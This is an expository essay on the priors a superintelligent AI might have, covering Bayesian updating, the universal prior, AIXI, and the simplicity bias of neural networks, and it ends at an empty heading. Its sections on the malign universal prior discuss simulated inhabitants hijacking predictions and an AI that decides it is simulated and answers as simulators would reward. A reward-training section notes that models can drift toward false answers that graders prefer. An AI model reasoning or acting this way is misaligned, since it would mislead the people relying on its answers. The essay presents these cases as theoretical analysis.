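# What Priors Real-World Superintelligences Might Have, and How Other Agents Complicate Them

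## What a prior is and what it does in an agent

A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to hypotheses about the world before it considers some body of evidence. The idea comes from Bayesian probability theory, which treats learning as revising these weights. It applies to people and computer programs, and it would also apply to a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Two superintelligences could see the same evidence and pursue the same goal but still act differently because they started with different priors.

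### Bayes' rule and the Bayesian mixture

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a claim about the world definite enough to fix a probability for each thing the agent might observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses a coin as an example. Somebody knows that the coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, but not which. Those are two hypotheses. The probability of the evidence under a hypothesis is the likelihood, so for one toss that lands heads the likelihoods are 0.4 and 0.6. The weight that a hypothesis has after the evidence comes in is its posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of a hypothesis H on evidence E:

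P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(E | H) is the likelihood. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1. Someone who starts at fifty-fifty and sees one head ends with a weight of 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 0.6 on the second.

Work on idealised AI agents usually writes the rule for a whole stream of observations. Let x stand for everything observed so far, ν for a single hypothesis, w(ν) for its prior weight and ν(x) for the probability of x under that hypothesis. The agent's overall forecast is then the Bayesian mixture:

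ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

The sum runs over the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses with positive prior weight. After the agent has seen x, the weight of ν becomes w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x), so a hypothesis gains weight exactly when it assigned the observations a higher probability than the mixture did. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, notes that this way of learning has no free parameters apart from the class and the weights.

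An agent that spreads its weight evenly must still choose which quantity to spread it over. Suppose a square has sides somewhere between 1 and 4 centimetres long, and ask how likely it is that the side is under 2. Even weight over lengths gives one third. Even weight over areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives one fifth. The physicists Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes looked for a prior that stays the same when the units or coordinates change, and their approach gives one half. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a prior the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any weights that are consistent with one another, while objective Bayesians also require the weights to be free from bias. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a third view, which judges a prior by whether the posteriors it leads to converge on the truth. These are all views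 about which prior an agent ought to have, which may differ from the prior a machine would in fact have.

### From weights to actions

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a policy as a function from histories of actions and observations to the agent's next action. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected value under the agent's prior, updated on what the agent observes. The agent's goal, not its prior, determines what counts as value.

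The coin example shows how much the prior can matter. Agents A and B both want money. A begins with equal weights, while B begins 90% sure that the coin is the 0.4 one. Both see the coin land heads once, and someone then offers each of them a bet that wins a dollar if the next toss is heads and loses a dollar if it is tails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight on the 0.6 coin | 0.50 | 0.10 |
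| Posterior weight after one head | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Forecast of heads on the next toss | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Expected value of the bet | +$0.04 | −$0.14 |
| Action | accepts | declines |

Neither agent has made a mistake in reasoning. More tosses could change B's decision, since each head multiplies B's odds on the 0.6 coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. B starts at odds of one to nine, so it will take the bet once it has seen six more heads than tails.

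### When evidence overrides a prior

People often answer worries about priors by saying that the data will swamp them, and there are theorems that support this under certain conditions. In one from *Essays on Learning and Induction*, if two agents' priors give probability zero to the same events, both agents are certain that their posteriors will merge as shared information accumulates. That condition is a serious restriction, and other conditions matter too.

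A third agent, C, gives the 0.6 coin zero prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood of the data, so a weight of zero stays zero. C could watch a million tosses with 600,000 heads and still forecast heads at 0.4. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes such a hypothesis as "refuted from the beginning".

When the possibilities form a continuum, an agent can give one of them zero weight and still be open to it. For example, an agent might spread its weight uniformly over every chance of heads between 0 and 1. The exact value 0.5 then has zero weight because it is an interval of no length, but the agent is still open to the coin being fair because every small interval around 0.5 has positive weight. Leike shows that the forecasts of a closely related rule, Laplace's, converge to the coin's true chance of heads, whatever that chance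 is. So for prediction, it can be enough for a prior to put weight close to the truth.

A tiny prior weight handicaps an agent much less than a zero weight does. If agent D has a prior of one in a million on the 0.6 coin, it needs 35 more heads than tails before it takes the bet. With a 0.6 coin, that surplus takes about 175 tosses to build up. Leike gives a general bound on the number of mistakes an agent can make when predicting a stream of bits that follows a fixed rule. Suppose the rule has prior weight c, and the agent always predicts the bit it thinks is more likely. Each time it is wrong, it gave the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability that the mixture assigns to the true stream so far drops by at least half. That probability can never fall below c, because the true rule alone contributes that much. The agent can therefore make at most log₂(1/c) mistakes.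 A weight of one in a million allows no more than 19, however long the stream is.

All this assumes that the prior gives the true rule some weight. A prior is realizable if its hypothesis class contains the truth, and misspecified if it does not. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known convergence theorem in 1962. In Leike's statement of it, if the agent's prior gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality, then with probability 1 its beliefs about the entire future converge to the true probabilities. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the theorem does not apply to agent A, which will grow more and more certain that the chance of heads is 0.6.

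No prior over streams of bits can cover every stream, as Leike shows with a construction by Shane Legg. For any agent that forecasts the next bit, there is a stream in which the next bit is always the one the agent thinks less likely (in a tie, the one it did not pick). The agent is wrong at every step, although anyone who knew the rule would always be right. Since a stream inside the agent's hypothesis class can cause only a limited number of mistakes, this one must lie outside it. Belot (2013) gives a related result for agents that see a binary sequence bit by bit and have to judge whether it encodes a rational number. For every Bayesian agent, a rich infinite family of sequences would prevent convergence to the truth. This is consistent with the merging theorems because the agent's prior gives those sequences a total probability of zero, so the agent can be certain that it will converge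 and still be wrong.

Even with a realizable prior, an agent needs enough data, and the amount depends on how much the rival hypotheses' predictions differ. B needed a surplus of six heads, which a 0.6 coin yields in about 30 tosses. If the two candidate chances were 0.49 and 0.51, with the same nine-to-one prior, B would need a surplus of 55 heads, which would take about 2,750 tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the old complaint that the long run might be too long, which is hard to dismiss when an agent must make a decision after 30 tosses.

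An agent that acts influences which evidence it gets, and some actions end its chance to learn. Leike contrasts video games, where a player who loses starts again, with a robot that drives off a cliff and "cannot learn from the mistake". Expecting an action to be such a mistake can do as much harm as making one, as Leike and Hutter prove for AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior gives some weight to every computable environment. For any computable policy, they build a "dogmatic prior" that puts most of its weight on a particular environment. This environment behaves as the agent would ordinarily expect as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of zero for ever after any deviation.

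Suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the construction's one parameter is 0.05. The punishing environment then has a weight of about 0.952, which leaves 0.048 for everything else. The expected reward from deviating is therefore at most 0.048, even if the agent would get a perfect reward under every other hypothesis. So the agent will stay with the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. While it obeys, its belief in the punishing environment never shifts, because that environment produces exactly the observations the agent would ordinarily expect. The agent will never discover the true environment, even if that environment has positive weight throughout.

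Leike and Hutter built this prior to be bad, so it shows what can happen to an agent with positive weight on the truth, but it isn't evidence that a real system would end up that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to added exploration as a partial remedy. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration can also do permanent damage, for example if a robot drives off a cliff. Leike's proof that Thompson sampling loses little in the long run compared with the best policy assumes that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

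### Written priors, implicit priors and the moment of commitment

In the coin examples and in AIXI, somebody writes the prior down, but most current AI systems have no written prior. A neural network learns by adjusting a large number of numerical parameters until its outputs fit its training data, and it contains no list of hypotheses with a weight for each. It still generalises in some ways rather than others. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, a network might continue with 16, as if it favoured doubling, or with 14, as if it favoured steps that grow by two. A trained system's implicit prior is the prior that best describes how it generalises. Researchers have to infer this prior from the system's behaviour, and it may describe that behaviour only roughly.

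What counts as a prior also depends on the moment, since the word means the weights held before the evidence in question. The posterior after one toss is the prior for the next. This matters once an agent can bind itself. Suppose that, before the first toss, B signs a contract never to bet on heads. After a long run of heads B would like to bet, but its conduct still reflects the one-in-ten weight it had when it signed. A very capable AI that made lasting commitments early would be in B's position. The prior governing its conduct might then be whatever it happened to believe when it made them, rather than anything its designers chose.

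### How the question arose

The question of what priors superintelligences might have comes from a 2024 exchange under a post by Martín Soto, who works on decision theory. The post was about updatelessness, the practice of following the policy that is best according to one's prior, even when later evidence would favour another act. A reader asked whether all possible priors could lead to optimal behaviour, given unlimited observations. Soto replied that this was certainly not true in general, but that he was concerned with the priors that superintelligences created in the real world might have. He expected those priors to leave out a great deal because the world is so complex, and he thought other agents made it far more complex.

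Soto was right to separate the two. A proof that some prior is disastrous does not show whether a real machine would have it, and a convergence theorem is reassuring only if the machine meets its conditions. So we need to ask which priors such systems could plausibly get from their designers or from training, what those priors would omit, and what the consequences would be. Legg's stream of bits, in which each bit is the opposite of the agent's forecast, seems artificial if the environment does not respond to those forecasts. But a rival agent that can predict them could produce something like it, and would sometimes have a reason to.

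## Priors that favour simple computable worlds

The best-known prior that a designer could write down for a very capable AI is the universal prior. It gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964. It has a strong guarantee for a predictor that has unlimited computing power and only watches the world, but a real AI would have limited computing power, would act, and would be part of the world it predicts.

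### How the universal prior makes predictions

The method starts with a programming language in which every program is a string of bits. It gives each program that prints a stream of bits a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far, and predicts with the weights of the rest. Suppose a language had only the four programs below, and the data so far were 0101.

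| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 3 | 1/8 | none (conflicts with the data) |
| Repeat 01 | 5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 0101, then 1 for ever | 8 | 1/256 | 1 |
| Repeat 01011 | 9 | 1/512 | 1 |

The three surviving programs have a total weight of 19/512, and the one that prints 0 next has 16/512. The forecast is therefore 84% for 0 and 16% for 1. A real language has infinitely many programs, and the probability of a string x is a sum over them:

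M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. M(x) is also the chance that a computer would print x if someone chose its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

Many hypotheses give probabilities rather than one definite stream. An equivalent form of the prior covers these too, namely the Bayesian mixture ξ from the previous section with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in ν.

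In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these forecasts converge to the truth if some program can compute the true probabilities. Call the true environment μ. As with the limit on mistakes in the previous section, the proof relies on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which here is 2^(−K(μ)). Let ξₜ and μₜ be the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment give to a 1 at step t. Then:

Σ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ)

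The sum runs over all time steps, and E is the average over the streams that μ could produce. If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347, so on average the forecast is off by more than 0.1 at most about 34,700 times. If the shortest program takes up a megabyte, the limit is about 277 million times.

The bound assumes that μ is computable and that the predictor has unlimited time to run every program. It also doesn't limit when the errors happen, so a predictor could be accurate for a century and then be badly wrong when someone relies on it.

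### AIXI and the choice of language

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this way of predicting to an agent that acts. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that follow. AIXI follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected total reward under this prior, usually with later rewards counting for less. Its estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it never takes can stay wrong forever.

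The weights depend on the programming language, because a hypothesis that takes ten bits in one language might take a thousand in another. But if a translator of c bits lets language B run any program written in language A, no hypothesis needs more than c extra bits in B, so switching from A to B lowers a hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of 2^c. This has little effect on prediction, since the limit on mistakes for a deterministic stream rises only by an amount proportional to c.

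Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such protection. Under their dogmatic prior, described in the previous section, the agent believes it will probably get zero reward forever if it leaves a chosen policy. With the construction's parameter at 0.05, as before, any program from the original language needs only about five extra bits in the dogmatic one. Such a small change of language would raise the limit on a predictor's mistakes by only a handful, but it could keep AIXI on the chosen policy for life. If that policy predicts only every third bit correctly, so does AIXI, which is worse than guessing at random.

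A designer could also insist on a short translator in the opposite direction. The length of that translator depends mainly on the complexity of the chosen policy, so this rule would exclude elaborate dogmas but not "do nothing". The designer would also still have to choose the language against which to measure all the others. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice based on how easily universal computers simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

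Leike and Hutter's other construction makes AIXI indifferent to what it does, provided it cares only about the next m steps. In the modified language, every program starts with an m-bit mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the computer flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program receives every possible string of actions with equal probability, and the agent expects the same rewards from every policy. Running an ordinary program in this language takes m extra bits, so for a long-lived agent it is much further from an ordinary language than the dogmatic one is.

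AIXI's best-known claim to being optimal is also weak. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two policies must choose differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give full reward for ever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice and nothing to one that makes the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not beat the first policy overall.

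Leike and Hutter also discuss BayesExp, an agent with added exploration. On average over time, it eventually does about as well as the best policy available from its current situation. To do this, it must take exploratory actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best policy achieves little there.

Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that make an agent behave terribly. A designer who used a universal prior would therefore need some reason besides its universality to trust the language used to define it.

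### What a real machine could compute

No program can compute the universal prior exactly. Doing so would require identifying every program that eventually prints the data, but a program that is still running may print more later or run forever without doing so. A computer can only approximate the prior, by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that matches. The total approaches the right value from below, but there is no general way to tell how much is missing.

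AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike proves that no program can settle on AIXI's actions, even if it can revise its answer any finite number of times. Such a program can settle on the actions of an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's. But nobody could tell when the program had finished revising, so this result gives little help to an agent that has to act by a deadline.

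Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the usual replies to these objections conflict. The reply to the worry about language is that universal priors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and the reply to the worry about computability is that computable approximations exist. But the approximations do not always converge, so an agent that has to use one can't rely on convergence to settle the worry about language.

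An approximation cannot keep the full guarantee because of Shane Legg's stream, described in the previous section, in which each bit is the one the agent thinks less likely. If a program can compute the agent's forecasts, a slightly longer program can compute that stream. The true universal prior therefore gives the stream positive weight, but the approximation gets every bit of it wrong.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative in 2002, called the speed prior, which favours programs that are fast as well as short. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, by Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2016), analyses a variant in which a program's weight is 2^(−length) divided by the number of steps it takes to print the data. Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. Running for a million steps lowers the weight as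 much as adding about 20 bits, and running for 10^120 steps lowers it as much as adding about 400.

Filan and his co-authors prove that their prior learns to predict any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Their method for computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n) for n bits of data. For ten bits, that number has more than 300 digits. They also prove that no method can compute the prior in polynomial time. So a speed prior is computable, but it is still far too slow to use directly, and its guarantee does not cover worlds whose probabilities take longer than polynomial time to estimate.

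### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. Every hypothesis in AIXI's class likewise takes the agent's actions as given and predicts its observations. AIXI could learn that a blow to its casing leads to low rewards, but none of its hypotheses could represent the blow changing the program that chooses its actions. A real AI would need to consider that possibility, because the hardware it runs on is part of the world.

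The obvious repair is to apply the universal prior to actions and observations as a single sequence, so that the agent's hypotheses also have to explain its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a very simple world, which copies each one-bit action back to the agent as its observation. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the observations, given the actions, falls towards zero. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, this probability never falls below a fixed positive level, because the copying world is one of the hypotheses.

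No program can compute a sequence of actions that has this effect, so none of the model's hypotheses fits the whole history, although a trivial rule explains half of it. The failure also comes partly from the universal prior assigning some probability to the sequence stopping at each step. If the model instead divides that probability among the possible next bits, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this change works for environments that involve chance.

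The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, and it may never produce a sequence that defeats its model. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that covers all action sequences, but it does not show that the agent would fail in practice.

Joint AIXI also differs in treating its own choices as evidence about the world. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made that action likely. If it considered pressing a button, for example, it would shift its beliefs towards worlds in which agents like it press the button, which could change what it expects the button to do.

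Even with these repairs, the agent is too large to fit inside the worlds it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI needs more computing power than any environment in its class can have, so a world that contains another AIXI also falls outside the class. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest towards placing the agent inside its world. In their 2012 model, the agent is only a collection of bits inside the computation that produces the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being embedded, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can tell us much about intelligence.

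### Simple worlds with inhabitants

Some short programs compute whole worlds, some of which might have inhabitants. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that these inhabitants could take control of the universal prior's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in more detail.

The argument starts from the fact that the universal prior penalises a program for its length but not for its running time. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. People who compete to write very short programs have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern from which intelligent life might eventually develop, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at intervals as the program's output. Xu estimates the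 total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The argument then assumes that agents with preferences appear in some of these worlds and come to control much of their surroundings. These agents discover that their physics is simple, and realise that anyone elsewhere who predicts with the universal prior must be giving weight to their world. If another civilisation bases important decisions on such predictions, the agents have a reason to influence the predictions. So they work out which events in their world probably count as output, and arrange those events to match what the other civilisation observes. Their world then keeps its weight while less accurate hypotheses drop out. When the other civilisation faces an important decision, the agents change the output to get the result they want.

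The data would not expose such a program beforehand, because it predicts correctly until the decision. Solomonoff's bound does not rule it out either, since the bound limits the total error and this plan needs only a few errors at the right moment. Xu argues that the switch need not make the program longer, because the program contains only the laws and starting state of a world, and the world's inhabitants decide to make the switch.

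The inhabitants' program also needs to be about as short as the best honest one. An honest program must compute the agent's universe, identify which physical object is the agent's sensor, and specify how that object's states become bits. As a rough gauge of the length this identification adds, it takes about 270 bits to pick out one cubic metre of the observable universe and about 60 more to pick out one second of its history, though a cleverer description might be much shorter. The inhabitants' program can leave out the sensor's location and encoding because the inhabitants can work out for themselves which observations to imitate. But if they divide their efforts evenly among N targets, each target gets only 1/N of the weight, which is the same as adding log₂(N) bits to the program.

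A lot depends on how many targets the inhabitants think are worth the effort. Xu guesses that they would care only about civilisations whose version of the prior makes the inhabitants' own world especially simple, perhaps between one in a million and one in a billion civilisations, and only about the most important one in a thousand decisions. Concentrating on those cases would multiply the inhabitants' weight there by a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. Each bit doubles or halves the odds between the two programs, so if these estimates were wrong by 50 bits in either direction, which seems quite possible, the conclusion could reverse.

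### Whether the inhabitants could succeed

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical reply to Christiano, mainly objects that the inhabitants can study their own physics but cannot observe the rule that turns events in their world into the program's output. In the discussion below it, the critic imagines a program with 80 output instructions, each with three possible forms. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and greater intelligence would not help the inhabitants guess.

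Christiano responded that the honest hypothesis has a similar problem. Very few output rules would read the bits from a camera on Earth, since the people who built the camera knew nothing about the program underneath their physics. Inhabitants who understood their physics could send a signal through many likely channels at once, for example with extremely high-energy events or star-sized patterns of matter. They would only need to make their signal easier to pick out than the camera's. The critic also doubted that sensible agents would spend resources on such a gamble. Christiano answered that even a 1% probability of their trying it would lower the weight of their hypothesis by just 7 bits. He is right that only the comparison with the honest program matters. But his view that the inhabitants would win by a huge margin rests on judgement, as he gives no calculation of how common the different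 output rules are.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, questions whether the inhabitants could understand their target well enough. They live in a computable world, so they cannot compute the universal prior, yet they have to predict what someone who uses it will do. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it is much easier than using it. One commenter replied that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This makes such a gap plausible here, but doesn't show that a good enough shortcut exists.

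Different groups of inhabitants might also want different things, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu suggests they could avoid this by taking turns at random. If a hundred worlds had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1% and expect about 1% of the benefits. Xu also considers a speed prior as a defence, since it would penalise the very long time the inhabitants need to evolve, learn their physics and simulate other worlds. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, and a program that only simulates the agent's universe from the beginning would be heavily penalised too.

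Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument for malignity depends little on the universal prior. For example, people might ask a superintelligent system whether to go to war. The system might reason that simulations of important moments like this one may far outnumber the real ones, and that whoever runs them may reward a particular answer. It would then conclude that it is probably in a simulation and give the answer the simulators would reward. This argument relies on the number of simulations, whereas Xu's relies on short descriptions, but the system makes the same mistake in both.

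Matolcsi mainly blames the question people put to the system. They asked which choice would probably lead to good observations, when they should have asked which would do the most good. A decision in the real world may shape the future of a civilisation, while the same decision in a simulation run with little compute affects very little. An agent that took this into account would act mostly as if it were in the real world, even if it thought it probably wasn't. This reasoning would not protect AIXI, because AIXI maximises the rewards it receives, and a simulator can supply those. So the danger depends on the agent's goal as well as its prior.

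One reviewer of Xu's post also thinks the problem goes beyond the universal prior, but attributes it to hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. These hypotheses, which are those of the video-game player, must explain why the agent sees the world from one particular place. The laws of physics alone do not explain this, but a simulation built around the agent does. On this view, any powerful agent with such hypotheses and a preference for simple explanations is at risk, and a speed prior would not help much. Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind, because one should also doubt the reasoning behind it.

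Cole Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously for a related reason, given in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior does not assume that its predictions come from a computer inside the world. Anyone who makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so the prior leaves out something we know, and an attacker might be able to exploit this. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the attack would work. A commenter on the post expects the argument to fail once somebody tries to state it formally, and adds that a robot could only use an approximation of the universal prior, to which the argument may not apply.

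Xu and Matolcsi also doubt that the argument matters much in practice, at least for now. The reviewer's version is harder to dismiss by pointing out that nobody can compute the universal prior. It assumes only that the agent prefers simple hypotheses, can reason well enough to think about other worlds, and centres its hypotheses on its own observations. If the agent's hypotheses instead described a world in which it was one object among many, a simulation built around the agent would lose much of its advantage as an explanation.

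## The priors that trained AI systems acquire

Most current AI systems have only an implicit prior. It comes from the neural network's design, its random initial weights, the training procedure and the data. Developers often change it further by rewarding some outputs more than others.

### Simplicity before training

A neural network computes some function even before training, when its parameters are random numbers. If some functions turn up more often than others, the network has a prior in a fairly literal sense, where a function's weight is the chance that random parameters produce it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured these weights for functions that take seven bits and return one bit. Each function has 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

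The researchers drew random parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a measure based on data compression. The probability of drawing a function fell roughly as 2^(−K), much as the universal prior's weights fall with program length.

The exact rate at which the weights fall matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. Weights that fall as 2^(−K) cancel this growth, so simple functions as a group are about as likely as complex ones. If the weights fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead, functions with a complexity of 100 would together be 32 times as likely as those with a complexity of 50. At 2^(−0.5K), they would be over 30 million times as likely.

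Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity by giving the initial parameters a wider spread. They trained networks with the stronger and the weaker preference on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Even the weaker preference gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average weight, but there were too many complex functions for this to offset.

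The experiment also separates the starting prior from the effect of training. The researchers multiplied the untrained network's prior weight on each level of complexity by a measure of how well functions of that complexity fit the data. The result closely predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions. So the usual training procedure, which reduces error through many small adjustments, acted roughly like Bayesian updating on the network's initial prior.

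These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify images, but those were too large for them to repeat the full Bayesian calculation. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the training procedure adds. Their result makes it plausible that a superintelligence built from neural networks would start with a bias towards simple functions, but it doesn't show how much of that bias would survive the rest of its training.

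Unlike the universal prior, the bias is also limited by how much computation the network can do per forecast. A short program that runs for a trillion steps has a high universal weight, but a network that performs only ten layers of computation cannot run it. Simulating one of the inhabited worlds of the previous section would take far too much computation for a single pass. A network might still reason about such a world in outline, particularly if it can write out intermediate steps or run other software.

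### The training data as a prior

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but its forecasts still adapt to the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. The parameters left by training encode the prior for this learning, and in an ideal case we can state that prior exactly. Suppose developers generate each training sequence by picking a source ν with probability w(ν) and sampling from it. A network with the lowest possible prediction loss on these sequences makes the same forecasts as the Bayesian mixture ξ with weights w(ν). If nine in ten sequences came from coins with a 0.4 chance of heads and the rest from coins with a 0.6 chance, a perfectly trained network would start with agent B's prior from the first section.

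Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, used this fact to push networks towards the universal prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, up to 256 symbols long, one symbol at a time. They tried five kinds of network in three sizes. Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs. The networks also did worse on sequences from longer programs, as expected of a universal predictor.

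Nobody can compute the universal prior's forecasts to check how close the networks came, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler family of sources for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal forecasts. The largest transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, matched those forecasts on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. The largest LSTM, an older design, nearly matched them too. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the transformers failed because they labelled each symbol with its position and had not been trained on any label above 256. If that is right, a small engineering choice determined how the transformers generalised beyond their training data, and testing them only at the training length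 would not have revealed this.

Good prediction is also weak evidence that a network has anything like the universal prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any decent predictor exploits statistical regularities, so low prediction loss does not show that a model weights programs by their length. A network trained on random programs also has to learn which distribution those programs came from. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the ideal learner for this situation, which spreads weight over many universal priors, but no program can compute it either. Language models, however, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a universal prior need not give much weight to the tasks people care about.

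A real network never reaches the lowest possible loss, and the shortfall matters most for rare sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total loss on a sequence is on average η bits above the best possible. For a source with prior weight w, they prove this limit on the total squared error of its forecasts:

total error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w), approximately

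If a source has a weight of one in a million and the network is only 0.01 bits short of the ideal, the first term contributes about 22 and the second about 11,000. The first term reflects the loss from having to learn which source is the true one.

Li and Teng construct an example showing that errors of this order can occur. Their predictor matches the ideal one except after a particular opening sequence, which has a probability of one in a million under the ideal mixture. After that opening, it treats the next 10,000 bits as fair coin tosses. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit to the loss, but because the opening is so rare, the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In a world that always produces that opening, however, the predictor always makes those 10,000 uninformed forecasts.

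The extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over sources in proportion to their frequency in training. A model can therefore do very well on broad tests and very badly in an uncommon situation. Li and Teng also consider what happens if the mix of sources changes after training. If no source becomes more than C times as common as before, the average error grows at most in proportion to log C + Cη. If one kind of situation made up 1% of training and all of later use, C would be 100, which does little harm when η is 0.01. The harm can be large for situations that hardly appeared in training. Li and Teng chose the flaw in their predictor to be as damaging as possible, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it, but ordinary tests would be unlikely to find it if it did.

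### What training by reward changes

Developers usually follow this predictive training with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this stage typically uses the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy and does not use its forecasts of how the world will change.

In one common version, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If P(y) is the old probability of an output y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

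P_new(y) ∝ P(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 10% and the only alternative 90%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.25, the odds on the first answer rise by a factor of about 55, and its probability becomes 86%. As in Bayes' rule, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But the model has learned only which answer gets rewarded, so if graders prefer a false answer, training moves the model towards it in the same way. It may be hard to tell from outside whether the model's beliefs have changed or only its answers.

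### Whether language models update as Bayesians do

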